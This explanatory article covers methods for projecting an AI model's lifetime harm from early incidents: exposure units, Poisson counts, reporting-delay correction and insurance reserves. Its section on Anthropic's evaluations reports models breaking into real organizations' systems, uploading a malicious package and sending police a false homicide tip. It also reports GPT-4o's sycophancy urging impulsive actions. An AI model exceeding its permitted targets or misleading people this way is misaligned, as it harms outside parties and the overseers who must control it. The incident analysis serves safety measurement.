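# Projecting the lifetime harm of a deployed AI model from early incidents

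## What a lifetime projection estimates

A lifetime projection estimates all the harm an AI model will cause before people stop using it, based on the first few incidents after its release. In one such incident, a user might follow the model's bad medical advice, or an agent built on the model might delete a customer's files. Aviation regulators make similar estimates when they find a fault in an aircraft already in service, as do insurers when they price a policy. The practice is new for AI models, and most of the methods come from those older fields.

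A developer whose model has caused six incidents has to decide whether to leave it alone, restrict it or withdraw it, and that decision depends on how many more incidents to expect. Regulators face much the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice require providers to monitor their models after release, but that neither text specifies a method for analyzing the data. Insurers use the estimate directly to set premiums. The pricing formula for AI agents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) starts from severity times probability times usage.

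### The terms

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system contributed to a specified kind of harm. "Contributed" is deliberately broad. The OECD definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". It also allows a series of events to count as one incident, so an analyst has to decide in advance whether 300 people misled by the same faulty answer count as one incident or 300.

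A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent issues a command to wipe a database and an engineer cancels it in time. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards", separate from incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "incident" for both, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Two databases can therefore give very different counts for the same model even if neither contains an error. Near misses are evidence about future harm, but an analyst has to multiply their number by the chance that such an event causes harm, because adding them directly to the harm count inflates it.

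Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a given harm to occur, measured in a countable unit such as conversations, users or tasks given to an agent. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the autonomous miles in California's vehicle records. The right unit is often far less obvious than miles. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, meaning the average if the same release could be repeated many times. Severity is the amount of harm one incident causes, in deaths, dollars or some other measure. The lifetime runs from a model's release until nobody uses it.

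The number of harmful incidents can't show how dangerous a system is without a measure of exposure, such as how much the system is used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where a fleet that covers more miles has more chances to crash. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support on those subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Failures therefore increased by two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. These are rough figures, extrapolated from OpenAI's published data to all other chatbots, and the team's own simulation found only a 59 percent probability that use was growing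 while harm per conversation fell.

### The basic formula

Take one kind of harm and one week. If people hold 100 million conversations with a model, and the incident rate is one per 50 million conversations, the expected number of incidents is two. If an average incident costs its victims $30,000, the expected harm is $60,000. Do the same for every week of the lifetime and every kind of harm, and add up the results:

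H = Σ_k Σ_t E_k(t) × λ_k(t) × S_k(t)

Here H is expected lifetime harm, k runs over the kinds of harm and t over the weeks, and Σ means "add up over". E is exposure, λ (lambda) is the incident rate and S is mean severity. These three depend on k because fraud and self-harm, for example, have different victims and opportunities, and on t because any of them can change during the model's lifetime. Adding up different kinds of harm requires a common unit; without one, the analyst has to report a separate total for each kind.

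The closest working precedent is in aviation. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, written for engineers at the US aviation regulator, explains how to estimate the expected deaths from a fault over the remaining life of a fleet. Engineers first calculate the expected number of faults by multiplying the fault's frequency per flight hour by the hours each aircraft flies per day, the number of days and the number of aircraft. They then multiply that number by the chance that a fault leads to an unsafe outcome such as a crash, the number of people on board and the share of them who would die. If a fault can lead to several outcomes, they usually add up the expected deaths from each.

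Two of the handbook's rules apply directly to AI models. First, the total is the harm expected if nobody orders a fix, not a prediction that regulators will do nothing. Second, engineers should enter their best estimates rather than deliberately cautious ones, then vary one or two to see how much the total changes.

FAA staff ran this calculation for the Boeing 737 MAX in December 2018, after the first fatal crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they projected that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes in 30 years, with over 2,900 deaths, unless Boeing corrected the flight-control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the correction, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

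The second crash provides a check on the projection. Spread evenly, the projected 15 crashes over 30 years and 4,800 aircraft come to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The two crashes were about five months apart, and the fleet never exceeded 387 aircraft in that time, so it accumulated at most about 160 aircraft-years. At the projected rate, the chance of another crash in that window was below 2 percent. Either the second crash was very bad luck or the projected rate was too low. The projection multiplied seven terms, so one bad guess could have made the rate too low. The Committee suspects the rate was too low because FAA analysts had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to the malfunction, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

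### The Poisson process

The formula gives an average. To know how far the actual count may stray from it, an analyst needs a model of how incidents arrive, and the usual choice is a Poisson process. Picture every conversation as a lottery ticket with a minute chance of an incident, where no ticket's result affects any other's. With very many tickets and a very small chance on each, the number of incidents follows a simple law. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly n incidents is

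P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! equal to 1). When the expected number is two, for instance, the chance of no incidents at all is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. The typical scatter around the average, the standard deviation, is the square root of m.

The failure rate may be constant or may vary over time. For a constant rate, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the FAA's method, multiplies the rate by the remaining flight hours to get the expected number of failures. The gaps between failures then follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a month without failures does not make the next one any more likely. The review also warns that leaving out the uncertainty in the rate itself can mislead the people who act on the total.

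For AI models, the doubtful assumption is that incidents occur independently. A jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) can spread online and produce a dozen incidents in a week, and a bad update can reach every user at once. Trout and colleagues treat this as a central problem for insurers, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, and a single defect could affect many policyholders at the same time.

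Clustering increases the spread of the incident count but doesn't change its average, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the events are linked. Suppose the formula gives 20 incidents. If they are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the chance of a lifetime with no incidents is about two in a billion. If they instead come in batches of five, each from one shared cause, the expected number of batches is four, the standard deviation rises to 10, and the chance of a lifetime with no incidents is nearly 2 percent. Batches also make the rate harder to estimate, because six incidents from two causes provide little more information about it than two independent incidents.

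### What counts as "the model"

A failure rate per flight hour makes sense for an aircraft part because the part stays the same, but companies change chatbots while keeping the same product name. They alter the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the filters that block certain requests or answers, and the tools the chatbot can use, all of which affect its behavior.

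OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of launch. Another update, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 to soften the effect and began restoring an earlier version on April 28, so the name "GPT-4o" referred to at least three different systems within a week.

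A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three product changes, including a lower default reasoning effort, and reports that the weights were unaffected. Anthropic says that another of the changes, an April 16 system prompt instruction to make answers less wordy, hurt coding quality, and that it removed the instruction four days later. The changes reached different slices of traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce at first. The complaints were about quality, not harm, but an incident rate could change in the same way, and with only a handful of incidents, probably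 nobody would notice.

The same weights can also be used in many products. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on one foundation model can have radically different failure profiles, depending on their guardrails, prompts and setting. Anyone making a projection therefore has to specify what it covers. Usually that is everything a company serves under one product name between release and withdrawal. The projection also needs a dated log of changes, because an average over the first 12 weeks may include configurations that no longer exist.

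### Model M and two naive projections

Model M is an invented model with round numbers. Its use grows steadily from zero, reaching a rate of 10t million conversations a week t weeks after release. The total since release is then 5t² million conversations, or 720 million by the end of week 12. (This is less than 10 + 20 + … + 120 = 780 million because use also grows within each week.) Six incidents of the same kind occur in those 12 weeks. For simplicity, this example treats each one as occurring at the end of its week.

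| Incident | Week | Conversations since release (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 5 | 125 |
| 3 | 7 | 245 |
| 4 | 9 | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 |
| 6 | 11 | 605 |

Use stops growing after week 12 and stays at 120 million conversations a week. The developer plans to retire Model M at the end of week 52. That leaves 40 weeks and 4,800 million conversations, more than six times the exposure so far.

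The number of incidents projected for weeks 13 to 52 depends on whether the early rate is measured per week or per conversation. Six incidents in the first 12 weeks is half an incident a week, and at that rate the next 40 weeks would bring 20 more. Those six incidents occurred over 720 million conversations, which is one per 120 million, and at that rate another 4,800 million conversations would bring 40 more.

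Both analysts did the arithmetic correctly on the same six incidents. The first in effect measured exposure in weeks, which implies that a week with 120 million conversations is no more dangerous than the first week, which had 5 million. That is hard to believe if incidents arise in conversations, but the record only barely favors the second analyst, who assumed a constant rate per conversation. Two incidents fell in the first six weeks and four in the last six. At a constant weekly rate, the expected split is three and three. At a constant rate per conversation, it is 1.5 and 4.5, because three-quarters of the conversations took place in the second half. Given six incidents in all, the chance of exactly a two–four split is 23 percent with a constant weekly rate and 30 percent with a constant rate per conversation.

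Luck cannot explain a gap this large either. If 20 were the true expected number and incidents were independent, the actual count would typically fall within four or five of 20. The gap comes from one decision about the denominator, and errors in any other term of the formula could be as large. If two more incidents had occurred in the first 12 weeks but gone unrecorded, the second analyst's 40 should have been 53. A safeguard that halved the rate per conversation from week 13 would reduce the 40 to 20, which matches the first analyst's answer but for a reason that analyst never considered. And if customers began to trust Model M with riskier work, so that the average incident did twice the damage, the remaining harm would double even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

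## Choosing the unit of exposure

The two projections for Model M differed by a factor of two because one analyst counted weeks and the other counted conversations. Conversations were the better choice, but an analyst could also have counted users, messages or tasks, and each may grow at a different rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that self-driving cars are almost the only use of AI with a reliable count of the opportunities for harm.

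### Why miles work for cars

Each mile a self-driving car drives exposes it to the risk of a crash. Vehicles log their miles automatically, a mile is the same length for every company, and a serious crash is hard to hide. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has also required companies to report crashes that meet set criteria if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, so the crash and mileage counts cover the same activity.

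Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

Even here, the team had to estimate the miles. An industry association publishes totals once a year, on dates that don't match calendar years, so for 2025 the team took the mileage announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled it up using Waymo's market share. Waymo had 49 percent of the miles and 68 percent of the crash reports, and the team used the average. Using 49 percent would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using 68 percent would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate probably fell, by between a fifth and a half. The 68 percent is a poor guide to miles, because Waymo's share of crash reports matches its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its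 competitors.

A general-purpose model has no single unit of exposure comparable to miles driven for cars, because its harms don't all come from one activity. When a user asks for a soup recipe, the model has no opportunity to delete a database or respond badly to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts.

Narrower uses have the same problem. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but discrimination happens in individual hiring decisions, and nobody knows how many of those decisions AI influences. In hospitals, Santoro finds that the unit could plausibly be every output of an AI system, every clinical decision made in response to an output, or every patient encounter in which a system is active. Suppose a hospital stay involves 300 outputs and ten decisions. Then one injury per 1,000 stays equals one per 10,000 decisions or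 one per 300,000 outputs. A vendor could quote the rate per output and a patients' group the rate per stay, and both would be correct even though their figures differ by a factor of 300.

### Comparing the candidates

The best unit for a projection is one whose incident rate stays steady as use changes, whatever the unit's size. Suppose Model M's conversations average ten messages. One incident per 120 million conversations is then one per 1.2 billion messages, and either rate gives 40 incidents for weeks 13 to 52. If conversations become twice as long from week 13, the rate per conversation still gives 40, but the rate per message gives 80. Which projection is right depends on whether the danger comes with each new request or with each further message. An analyst can't determine that from six incidents and has to argue it from how the harm happens.

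| Unit | Tracks the opportunity for | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as emotional dependence | Some people use the model far more than others |
| Conversations | One bad answer to one request, such as a wrong drug dose | Some conversations run to thousands of messages |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or messages | Errors that can occur anywhere in the output, such as a security flaw in code | Answers get longer without any new requests |
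| Agent tasks | Unauthorized actions, such as deleting files | Tasks differ greatly in length and in what the agent can reach |
| People targeted | Fraud and fake sexual images | Nobody records the failed attempts |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare source that reports the same harms by both user and message. About 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages. Attachment was therefore about twice as common as psychosis or mania by user and about three times as common by message, though both ratios are rough because the figures are heavily rounded.

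For suicide, OpenAI changed the definition along with the unit. It found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15 percent of weekly users, but its figure of 0.05 percent of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. A small percentage can also represent many people. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15 percent of 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people a week.

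Neither conversations nor messages may be the right unit of exposure for self-harm. Many of the suicides in the news followed exchanges of thousands of messages, and OpenAI tests long conversations separately because models have been less reliable in them. If the thousandth message is more dangerous than the first, an analyst needs separate rates for short and long conversations.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the people at risk may never have used the model. For investment scams that use deepfakes, each attempt on a victim counts as one opportunity for harm. The only firm number Mengesha and colleagues could find was the 249 million US adults who use the internet. That number has barely changed since 2023 and doesn't track how many scams people receive. Attackers also hide their attempts and adapt their methods, which makes deliberate harms even harder to measure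 this way.

### From a question to a trend

Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst choose a denominator and write it down. Every question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event to be counted and T the timeframe. In their self-harm question, S is conversations between US users and chatbots, O is a user seeking support, R is a harmful response and T is a calendar year.

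The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best available tier of evidence. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as the regulator's crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources. Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. At Tier 4 the analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or because the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines confidence in the result. Self-driving cars get only medium confidence because the crashes are Tier 1 but the miles are Tier 2.

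Sometimes the only honest choice is to abstain from classifying a trend, as with wrongful arrests after a faulty face-recognition match. Civil liberties lawyers documented two cases in 2024. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over roughly five years, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of theirs. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the share of US jurisdictions that used the technology (about 27 percent in 2024), but that share doesn't measure how often officers used it, so they judged the trend unclassifiable.

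Where the estimates are good enough, the team compares their growth. When exposure is rising, the team labels the case "Escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "Mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the label is "Concentrating" if harm per unit is rising and "Receding" if it is also falling. All other cases are "Unclassifiable".

A constant reporting bias cancels out when comparing two periods. If newspapers report one case in 50 in both years, the trend in reported cases is correct even though both counts are far too low. But a lifetime projection depends on the level as well as the trend, so a projection from those counts would be 50 times too low.

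Small counts can also make a constant incident rate look like a falling one. Model M had two incidents in its first six weeks and four in the next six, while its exposure tripled, so it counts as Mitigating. But if its rate per unit of exposure had been constant, at least two of the six incidents would still have fallen in the first six weeks 47 percent of the time. The team's classifier allows for measurement error but not for chance, so it would give Mitigating a weight of 100 percent if an analyst entered Model M's exact counts. The team's script for searching incident databases would abstain here, because it requires at least three matches in each period. Chance matters a great deal in a model's first weeks, though hardly at all when harms number in the millions.

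### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

No company publishes the number of conversations needed for the self-harm question, so the team estimated it. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18 percent were in the US, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75 to 60 percent. This gave 34 million US chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every week of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 average was roughly 155 million users a week, and 0.15 percent of that is about 230,000 a week, or 12 million over 52 weeks. The same steps give 4 million for 2024.

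These are user-weeks, not conversations. Someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot five times in one week counts once, and someone who does so once a week all year counts 52 times. The threefold growth in exposure comes entirely from growth in the number of users, because the team applied one prevalence measurement from October 2025 to every week since January 2024. OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its methods and users change.

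To estimate harm from exposure, the team assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in 60 percent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. At those rates, the estimate is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025.

The annual totals don't show a sharp rise and fall in harm. Applied month by month, the same inputs give about 135,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, roughly 650,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 in December 2025. On these figures, harm had returned to its starting level by the end of 2025, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a spike and reversal within a period. This is a serious flaw for a projection, because carrying the 2025 average of 33 percent into 2026 would predict four times as much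 harm per conversation as starting from December's 8 percent.

#### How firm is "Mitigating"?

The team weighted the self-harm case 58.6 percent Mitigating, 31.6 percent Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent Escalating. To get these weights, they guessed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two either way and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw, treating changes of less than about 5 percent as flat.

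The last step is a penalty for doubt about the direction of each trend. For each one, the team took the absolute difference between the chance that it was rising and the chance that it was falling, then multiplied the two results. Exposure was almost certainly rising, so it scores nearly 1. Harm per conversation fell in about 82 percent of draws and rose in about 14 percent, so it scores about 0.69. The product, 0.69, is the most that the four named classes can share, and the rest goes to Unclassifiable. On the team's inputs, the chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell is about 82 percent. The paper calls its weights probabilities, but the 58.6 percent is not this chance because it includes the penalty.

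The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If the true number of conversations were half the estimate, the number of harmful ones would halve too, and harm per conversation wouldn't change. Errors in the user counts therefore don't affect the finding that chatbots became safer per conversation, which depends on the shares of bad responses (60, 20 and 8 percent).

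Those percentages are unreliable because they come from test cases that OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the model does better in ordinary conversations than in these hard cases, both the 2.4 million and the 4 million are too high, perhaps by a lot.

The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the rate itself. In OpenAI's automated tests, undesired responses fell from 23 percent for the August version of GPT-5 to 9 percent for the October version, a drop of about 60 percent, and OpenAI estimates a 65 percent drop in real traffic. The earlier improvement, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, is less certain. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version found 52 percent fewer undesired answers, whereas a fall from 60 to 8 percent is a drop of 87 percent. If the clinicians'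 figure held for ordinary use, the rate in December 2025 would have been about 29 percent, and the number of harmful conversations that month would have been more than three times the estimate. The clinicians' ratings also matched one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

#### One company's figures for every chatbot

The largest assumption is that people talk about suicide as often with every other chatbot as with ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond as well as ChatGPT does. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026.

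Suppose competitors had a third of US use in 2025 and still gave bad responses in 60 percent of these conversations all year. The total for 2025 would then be a little over 5 million instead of 4 million, and the overall failure rate would be 42 percent instead of 33. That is still well below 60 percent, so the failure rate would still have fallen. It would have risen only if competitors had been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and then become much worse.

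The totals are far more sensitive to assumptions about competitors' users. Character AI, a service on which users talk to invented personas, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. Such services are popular with teenagers and built to agree with their users, and teenagers are involved in most of the widely reported suicides. If competitors' users were also three times as likely to raise the subject, there would have been about 20 million relevant conversations in 2025 and 10 million harmful ones. The study is therefore better evidence that chatbots were improving than of how much harm they did.

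A bad response also doesn't always lead to an injury. After removing duplicates and general articles, the team identified four harmed people in the OECD's news database for 2025, compared with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. News reports miss most cases, but most bad responses presumably don't lead to self-harm. The 4 million are therefore mainly near misses, and nobody has measured the chance that a harmful conversation leads to injury.

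### Anthropic's transcripts

A company that can read its own logs avoids most of this guesswork, but it still has to decide which logs to count. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have done so. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, in each of which a model broke into a real organization's systems. A rate calculated from these runs doesn't apply directly to customers' use, because the runs were evaluations and the models lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

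In each test, the model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its July search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

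| What goes in the denominator | Number | Harmful events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that could have reached the internet (July) | 141,006 | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| The same runs | 141,006 | 3 incidents | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access (September) | 9.2 million | 4 incidents | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts scanned (September) | 481 million | 4 incidents | 1 in 120 million |

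The highest rate is about 5,000 times the lowest, although they are based on nearly the same events. The six runs count as three incidents because four of them attacked the same company through the same misconfiguration. This is the clustering problem again, but it changes the rate only by a factor of two, and the rest of the difference comes from the choice of denominator.

Most of the 481 million transcripts offered no opportunity for this harm. They include training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from subagents (copies of a model that handle part of a larger task), so one job can produce several transcripts. Even the 9.2 million are too many, since a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model had a working connection. The 141,006 runs are the closest count of opportunities for harm, but they presumably include many in which the model solved the puzzle as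 intended.

In all four incidents, the model had an instruction to attack, an open connection and a prompt that set no limits on where to search. In at least three of them, it had also failed to reach its intended target or to get what it needed there. Anthropic later built a simulated version of this situation, in which the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs. With these runs as the denominator, the rate is far higher than one in 47,000.

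These percentages are probably too high for real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they regarded the situation as fake in some way, which it was. The percentages still illustrate how to split the incident rate into two parts: how often the dangerous situation arises, and how often the model acts harmfully when it does. If the situation arose in one agent task per million and the model acted harmfully in 30 percent of those cases, there would be about one incident per 3.3 million tasks. If it arose in one task per 10,000, there would be about one incident per 33,000 tasks. Anthropic has measured the second part in simulation but does not know how often such situations arise in deployment.

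Counting tasks may not be enough either, because the seven harmful runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An agent that works for 34 hours has far more chances to do damage than one that renames a file. If companies start giving agents longer tasks, a rate per task will understate future harm, so a rate per hour or per action would be safer.

The severity threshold also changes both the numerator and the denominator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident milder than the four break-ins. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An analyst who included such cases would have to search for all of them, and the denominator would be every run in which a model could submit something to a real website, whether or not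 anyone had asked it to attack.

### What developers would have to publish

Current reporting laws would provide some of the incident counts needed to calculate a rate of harm, but few of the exposure figures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires certain providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, while laws in California and New York cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few large developers. None of these laws requires the reports to be public, and the reports cover incidents rather than the amount of use.

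To calculate a rate, outsiders would first need weekly totals of users, conversations, messages and agent tasks, broken down by product, country and model version. Annual totals would hide shifts within a year, like the one in 2025. An average can also hide a high rate in one group, so breakdowns by age would matter for self-harm, and Santoro argues for similar ones by race, gender and insurance status in healthcare.

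Forecasters would also need the number of conversations that offered an opportunity for each kind of harm. OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure is a start, but a developer would have to publish such figures regularly, using a fixed definition and including the detector's error rates. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If a detector flagged 0.05 percent of all messages, and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 4,000, about half of the flagged messages would be false alarms.

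The failure rate should come from a random sample of real conversations and be reported with the sample size and the number of failures. OpenAI published only a relative reduction for real traffic. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 0.2 percent to 0.07 percent, and the expected number of incidents would differ by a factor of 100.

For agents, developers would have to report how many tasks had internet access or permission to change files, how long the tasks ran, and how often safeguards blocked an action. Santoro points out that most electronic health records don't mark which decisions AI informed, so hospitals have to start recording this before anyone can publish the number of such decisions as a denominator.

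## Counting incidents that are missed or reported late

An incident rate can be too low even when the exposure figures are perfect, because it counts only the incidents that somebody noticed, connected to the model and wrote down. Some of the missing incidents are reported later, and an analyst who knows how long reports usually take can estimate how many are still to come. Others are never reported, and estimating their number takes different methods and stronger assumptions.

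### Detection, attribution and reporting

An incident enters the record only if someone detects the harm, attributes it to the model and reports it. Multiplying the rates for these three steps gives the share of incidents recorded. If people detect half of all incidents, trace 40 percent of those to the model and report 30 percent of the ones they trace, the record contains 6 percent of the incidents, so six entries represent about 100.

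None of the organizations broken into during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic tried to contact them, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in, which dated from January 2026, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

All three obstacles affected the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police. A filter marked the email as spam, so nobody read it. An officer who had read it would have had little reason to suspect an AI, because the text was a first-person account from a supposed witness and the name and contact fields were blank. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic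 discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7. Anthropic reported the incident publicly on October 9, 83 days after the model submitted the tip.

Detection took 72 of those 83 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the delay to the order in which Anthropic searched its old transcripts. The company began the review in July with cybersecurity tests and reached "lower-risk" tests like this one last. This incident was easier to detect in one respect, because it happened in an internal test and Anthropic had the transcript, whereas a person harmed by a stranger's chatbot has no transcript to search.

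The number of incidents on record therefore depends on how hard people look. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI companies quickly found similar cases after OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a test in summer 2026. Nobody had previously discovered or disclosed those cases. An analyst who counted incidents by disclosure date would have seen a sudden rise that was partly due to increased searching.

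### Why recent weeks look safer than they were

By the end of week 12, people have had ten weeks to notice and report an incident from week 2, but only one week for an incident from week 11. A young record therefore contains fewer incidents from recent weeks than from earlier ones, even when the incident rate is constant. Late reports eventually complete the counts for those weeks, but by then the latest weeks are undercounted.

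Suppose that the reporting delays for Model M are exponential with a mean of six weeks. Under this assumption, a hidden incident is equally likely to surface in any given week, however long it has already been hidden. The chance that it surfaces within d weeks is

F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/6)

Suppose also that Model M has a constant incident rate per conversation. At the end of week 12, the record would contain on average 73 percent of the incidents from the first six weeks but only 33 percent of those from the next six, and only 8 percent of those from week 12 itself. An analyst who divided recorded incidents by conversations would see the rate fall by more than half between the two periods, even though the true rate stayed the same.

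These delays weaken the earlier evidence that Model M was becoming safer. Accounting for them changes the split expected under a constant rate from 1.5 early and 4.5 later incidents to 2.5 and 3.5. The actual split was two and four, so the early count is now slightly below what a constant rate would produce, when before it was slightly above.

### Correcting Model M for delay

The simplest correction weights each recorded incident by one divided by its chance of having been recorded by now. If incidents from a given week have a 25 percent chance of having been recorded, each recorded one counts as four.

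| Incident | Week | Weeks in which it could surface | Chance of surfacing by week 12 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 69% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 28% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 1 | 15% | 6.5 |

The weights add up to about 17, which raises the estimated rate from one incident per 120 million conversations to one per 42 million. The projection for weeks 13 to 52 rises from 40 incidents to 114.

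A single incident contributes 6.5 of the 17, because it surfaced within a week and only 15 percent of incidents do. If it had surfaced a little later, the analyst would have had five incidents and an estimate of 10.6. The assumed mean delay has just as large an effect. The total is about 11 if the mean is three weeks and 31 if it is 12 weeks.

The average of the delays already on record is far lower than the true mean delay, because incidents with long delays are often not on record yet. The week-11 incident, for example, can't have a recorded delay of more than one week. If the true mean is six weeks, the six recorded delays would average only about 1.9 weeks, and an analyst who used 1.9 as the mean would estimate eight incidents, less than half of the 17. Statisticians call this right truncation. Analysts can correct for it by fitting a delay curve that takes into account the longest delay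 each incident could have shown, or they can use the curve from an older model whose late reports have had time to arrive.

Exponential delays are also an assumption made for convenience. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared several curves for the time between self-driving-car incidents and the news reports about them. A log-normal curve, which allows for many quick reports and a few extremely late ones, fitted better than an exponential one. On the fitted curve, half of the reports appear within about 17 days, but 12 percent take more than a year. The choice of curve affects the estimate for Model M. With the log-normal curve, its six incidents become 11, because quick reports are more common and the recent incidents need smaller weights. However, news coverage of car crashes may be a poor guide to delays for chatbots.

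### How insurers handle late claims

Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers haven't claimed for yet. They set aside money for these claims, called an incurred-but-not-reported (IBNR) reserve. For Model M, the equivalent is an estimated 11 unrecorded incidents, which is the estimated total of 17 minus the six recorded.

The best-known way to calculate this reserve is the chain-ladder method. It groups events by when they happened and measures how much each group's count grew as the group aged. In this invented example, an analyst working at the end of March assumes that nothing surfaces more than three months late. The numbers in brackets are estimates.

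| Month of incident | Known after one month | Known after two months | Known after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| February | 12 | 18 | (21.6) |
| March | 8 | (12) | (14.4) |

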